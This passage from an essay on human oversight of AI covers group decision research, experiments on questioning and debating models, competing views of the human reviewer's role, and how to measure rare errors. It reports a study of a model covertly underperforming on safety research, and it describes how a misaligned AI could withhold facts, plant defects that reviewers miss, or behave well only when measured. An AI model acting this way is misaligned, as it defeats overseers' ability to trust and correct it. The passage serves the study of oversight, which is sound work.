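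Research on groups mostly assumes that members want the same thing. The students in the hidden-profile experiments wanted to find the best candidate but failed to mention what they knew. Reminders, facilitators and better questions can help such a group, but they may do little if a member wants the group to fail.

How well an AI under oversight performs may depend on what the work is for. *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (OpenAI, November 2026) reported that one of OpenAI's models did worse work on some safety research without disclosing it. A human paired with such a model would be wrong to trust it on that research because of its record on other work.

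When the AI doesn't share the human's goals, all the conditions that help groups are weaker. The AI can withhold the one fact that matters, make a wrong answer look proven, or put its errors where people are least likely to look. The programmers in the coding experiment missed some silent defects far more often than others. An AI that deliberately planted a defect could choose the kind they miss, so their average success at catching defects would greatly overstate how well review protects against such an AI.

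Some of the methods that work on today's models depend on their being careless rather than dishonest. In another experiment by Recchia and colleagues, 192 people questioned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 about four problems each. When the researchers had asked it directly beforehand, it had got three of each person's four problems right. People ended up at 71%, below the AI's 75%. But they did give the right answer in 72 cases where the AI's original answer was wrong, and the transcripts show how:

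- In 40 cases, people caught the AI contradicting itself, pieced together the answer from what it told them, or both.
- In 20 cases, the AI simply gave the right answer this time.
- The other 12 were mostly slips or lucky guesses.

A competent liar would avoid contradictions and keep to its story when asked again. An honest AI with a consistent false belief would be just as hard to catch by checking for inconsistencies.

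Half of the participants in this experiment first read the AI's arguments for both possible answers. They were not significantly more accurate overall, but they did better on the problems the AI had got wrong. This is some support for debate, which rewards each AI for exposing flaws in the other's argument, so the AIs don't need to share the judge's goal. Their goals do have to conflict, because two debaters that both benefit from hiding a fact have no reason to reveal it.

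People may also begin with too much trust in the model. For example, a reviewer judging whether a model's account of its own goals is truthful already knows that the model is usually right about law and medicine. Recchia and colleagues warn that this belief can bias her before any oversight method begins, even if she never sees the model's answer.

### Three views of the human's role

One view is that people should take part only where the pair beats the AI alone. When the AI is better than the person, adding the person usually lowers accuracy, and each correct answer a reviewer overturns can harm someone. Expert time is scarce, and a reviewer who adds nothing can make an unsafe system look safe. Google DeepMind's fact-checkers improved on the AI by judging only 15% of the sentences, so this view can still leave people with useful work.

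The evidence for this approach would be gains that hold up on new cases and with new models, along with random checks that find no serious surprises in the AI's unreviewed work. The approach's weakness is that someone must already know the right answers to find out where people help. A dishonest AI could also behave well on exactly the cases used for measurement.

Others would keep people involved even where they lower average accuracy. *Human-AI Complementarity* gives several reasons. People's values change, and an AI can't learn what people want in a completely new situation without asking them. AI raters might one day sabotage the ratings, while institutions have long experience of guarding against dishonest people. Those affected by a decision may also reasonably want a person to answer for it, and the EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems. On this view, it is worth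 losing a point or two of accuracy to reduce the risk of all the raters failing in the same way, as they might if they were all AIs.

Human reviewers are useful as insurance only if they catch errors that several AIs share, so such catches are the evidence to look for. Evidence that AI raters' predictions of people's preferences go out of date would also support keeping human reviewers. But reviewers may just approve what the AI recommends, which provides neither independence nor real accountability. The argument from values is also narrower than it seems. People are the authority on what they themselves want, but a paid rater guessing which reply another user preferred is making a prediction, and an AI may predict better.

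The remaining view is that human judgment should be kept separate from the AI's. The AI does the work, and people judge a random sample of it without seeing the AI's verdicts. A disagreement leads to an investigation rather than an automatic change, so people can't spoil right answers, and the AI can't persuade them to drop their corrections. The audit also estimates how often the AI is wrong, which is hidden when people and the AI decide jointly.

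This view gains support if unaided auditors keep finding errors that AI raters miss, and if those findings lead to repairs. The drop in corrections among committees that saw Sonnet's suggestions is tentative evidence for it. But auditing a sample catches only a few of the individual errors, so it can't replace checking an action that could do irreversible damage. As AI improves, fewer people will be able to judge its work unaided, so auditors will need tools. Shi and colleagues suggest evidence, tests and subtasks that people can verify. For now, a separate audit seems the safest default for oversight work, with people also reviewing the most dangerous actions before they happen.

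### Rare errors and missing answer keys

Average accuracy can't show which view is right if a few errors matter far more than the rest. Suppose an AI takes 100,000 actions, 100 of them seriously harmful, and a company can use either an AI rater alone or an AI rater and a person together to review the actions.

| | Accuracy | Harmful actions missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI rater alone | 98% | 50 | 1,950 |
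| Rater and person | 96% | 20 | 3,980 |

The pair makes twice as many errors, so it has negative synergy when measured by average accuracy. But it stops 30 more harmful actions, while raising 2,030 more false alarms. It is the better choice if missing a harmful action is more than about 68 times as bad as a false alarm, which is easy to believe if the action is deleting a hospital's records and the false alarm is a two-minute delay.

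Rare errors are also hard to measure. To be 95% confident that fewer than one verdict in 1,000 is seriously wrong, an auditor who never misses an error has to check about 3,000 random verdicts and find no serious errors. An auditor who catches only 37% of errors, like the committees that judged Sonnet's questions without help, has to check about 8,200. If the AI chooses errors that auditors tend to miss, finding none in even that many checks is weak evidence that errors are rare.

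Some work has no answer key. *Human-AI Complementarity* predicts that experts will find it harder to supply reliable answers as AI improves, and suggests that there may already be no good way to get them on moral questions. Without reliable answers, a team can't calculate H, AI or HAI, so it can't test for synergy. It can still plant faults, as McAleese and colleagues did, and count how many each arrangement catches. It can also count the real faults each arrangement finds that other people confirm after seeing the evidence. Both methods miss faults that nobody knows how to plant or prove.
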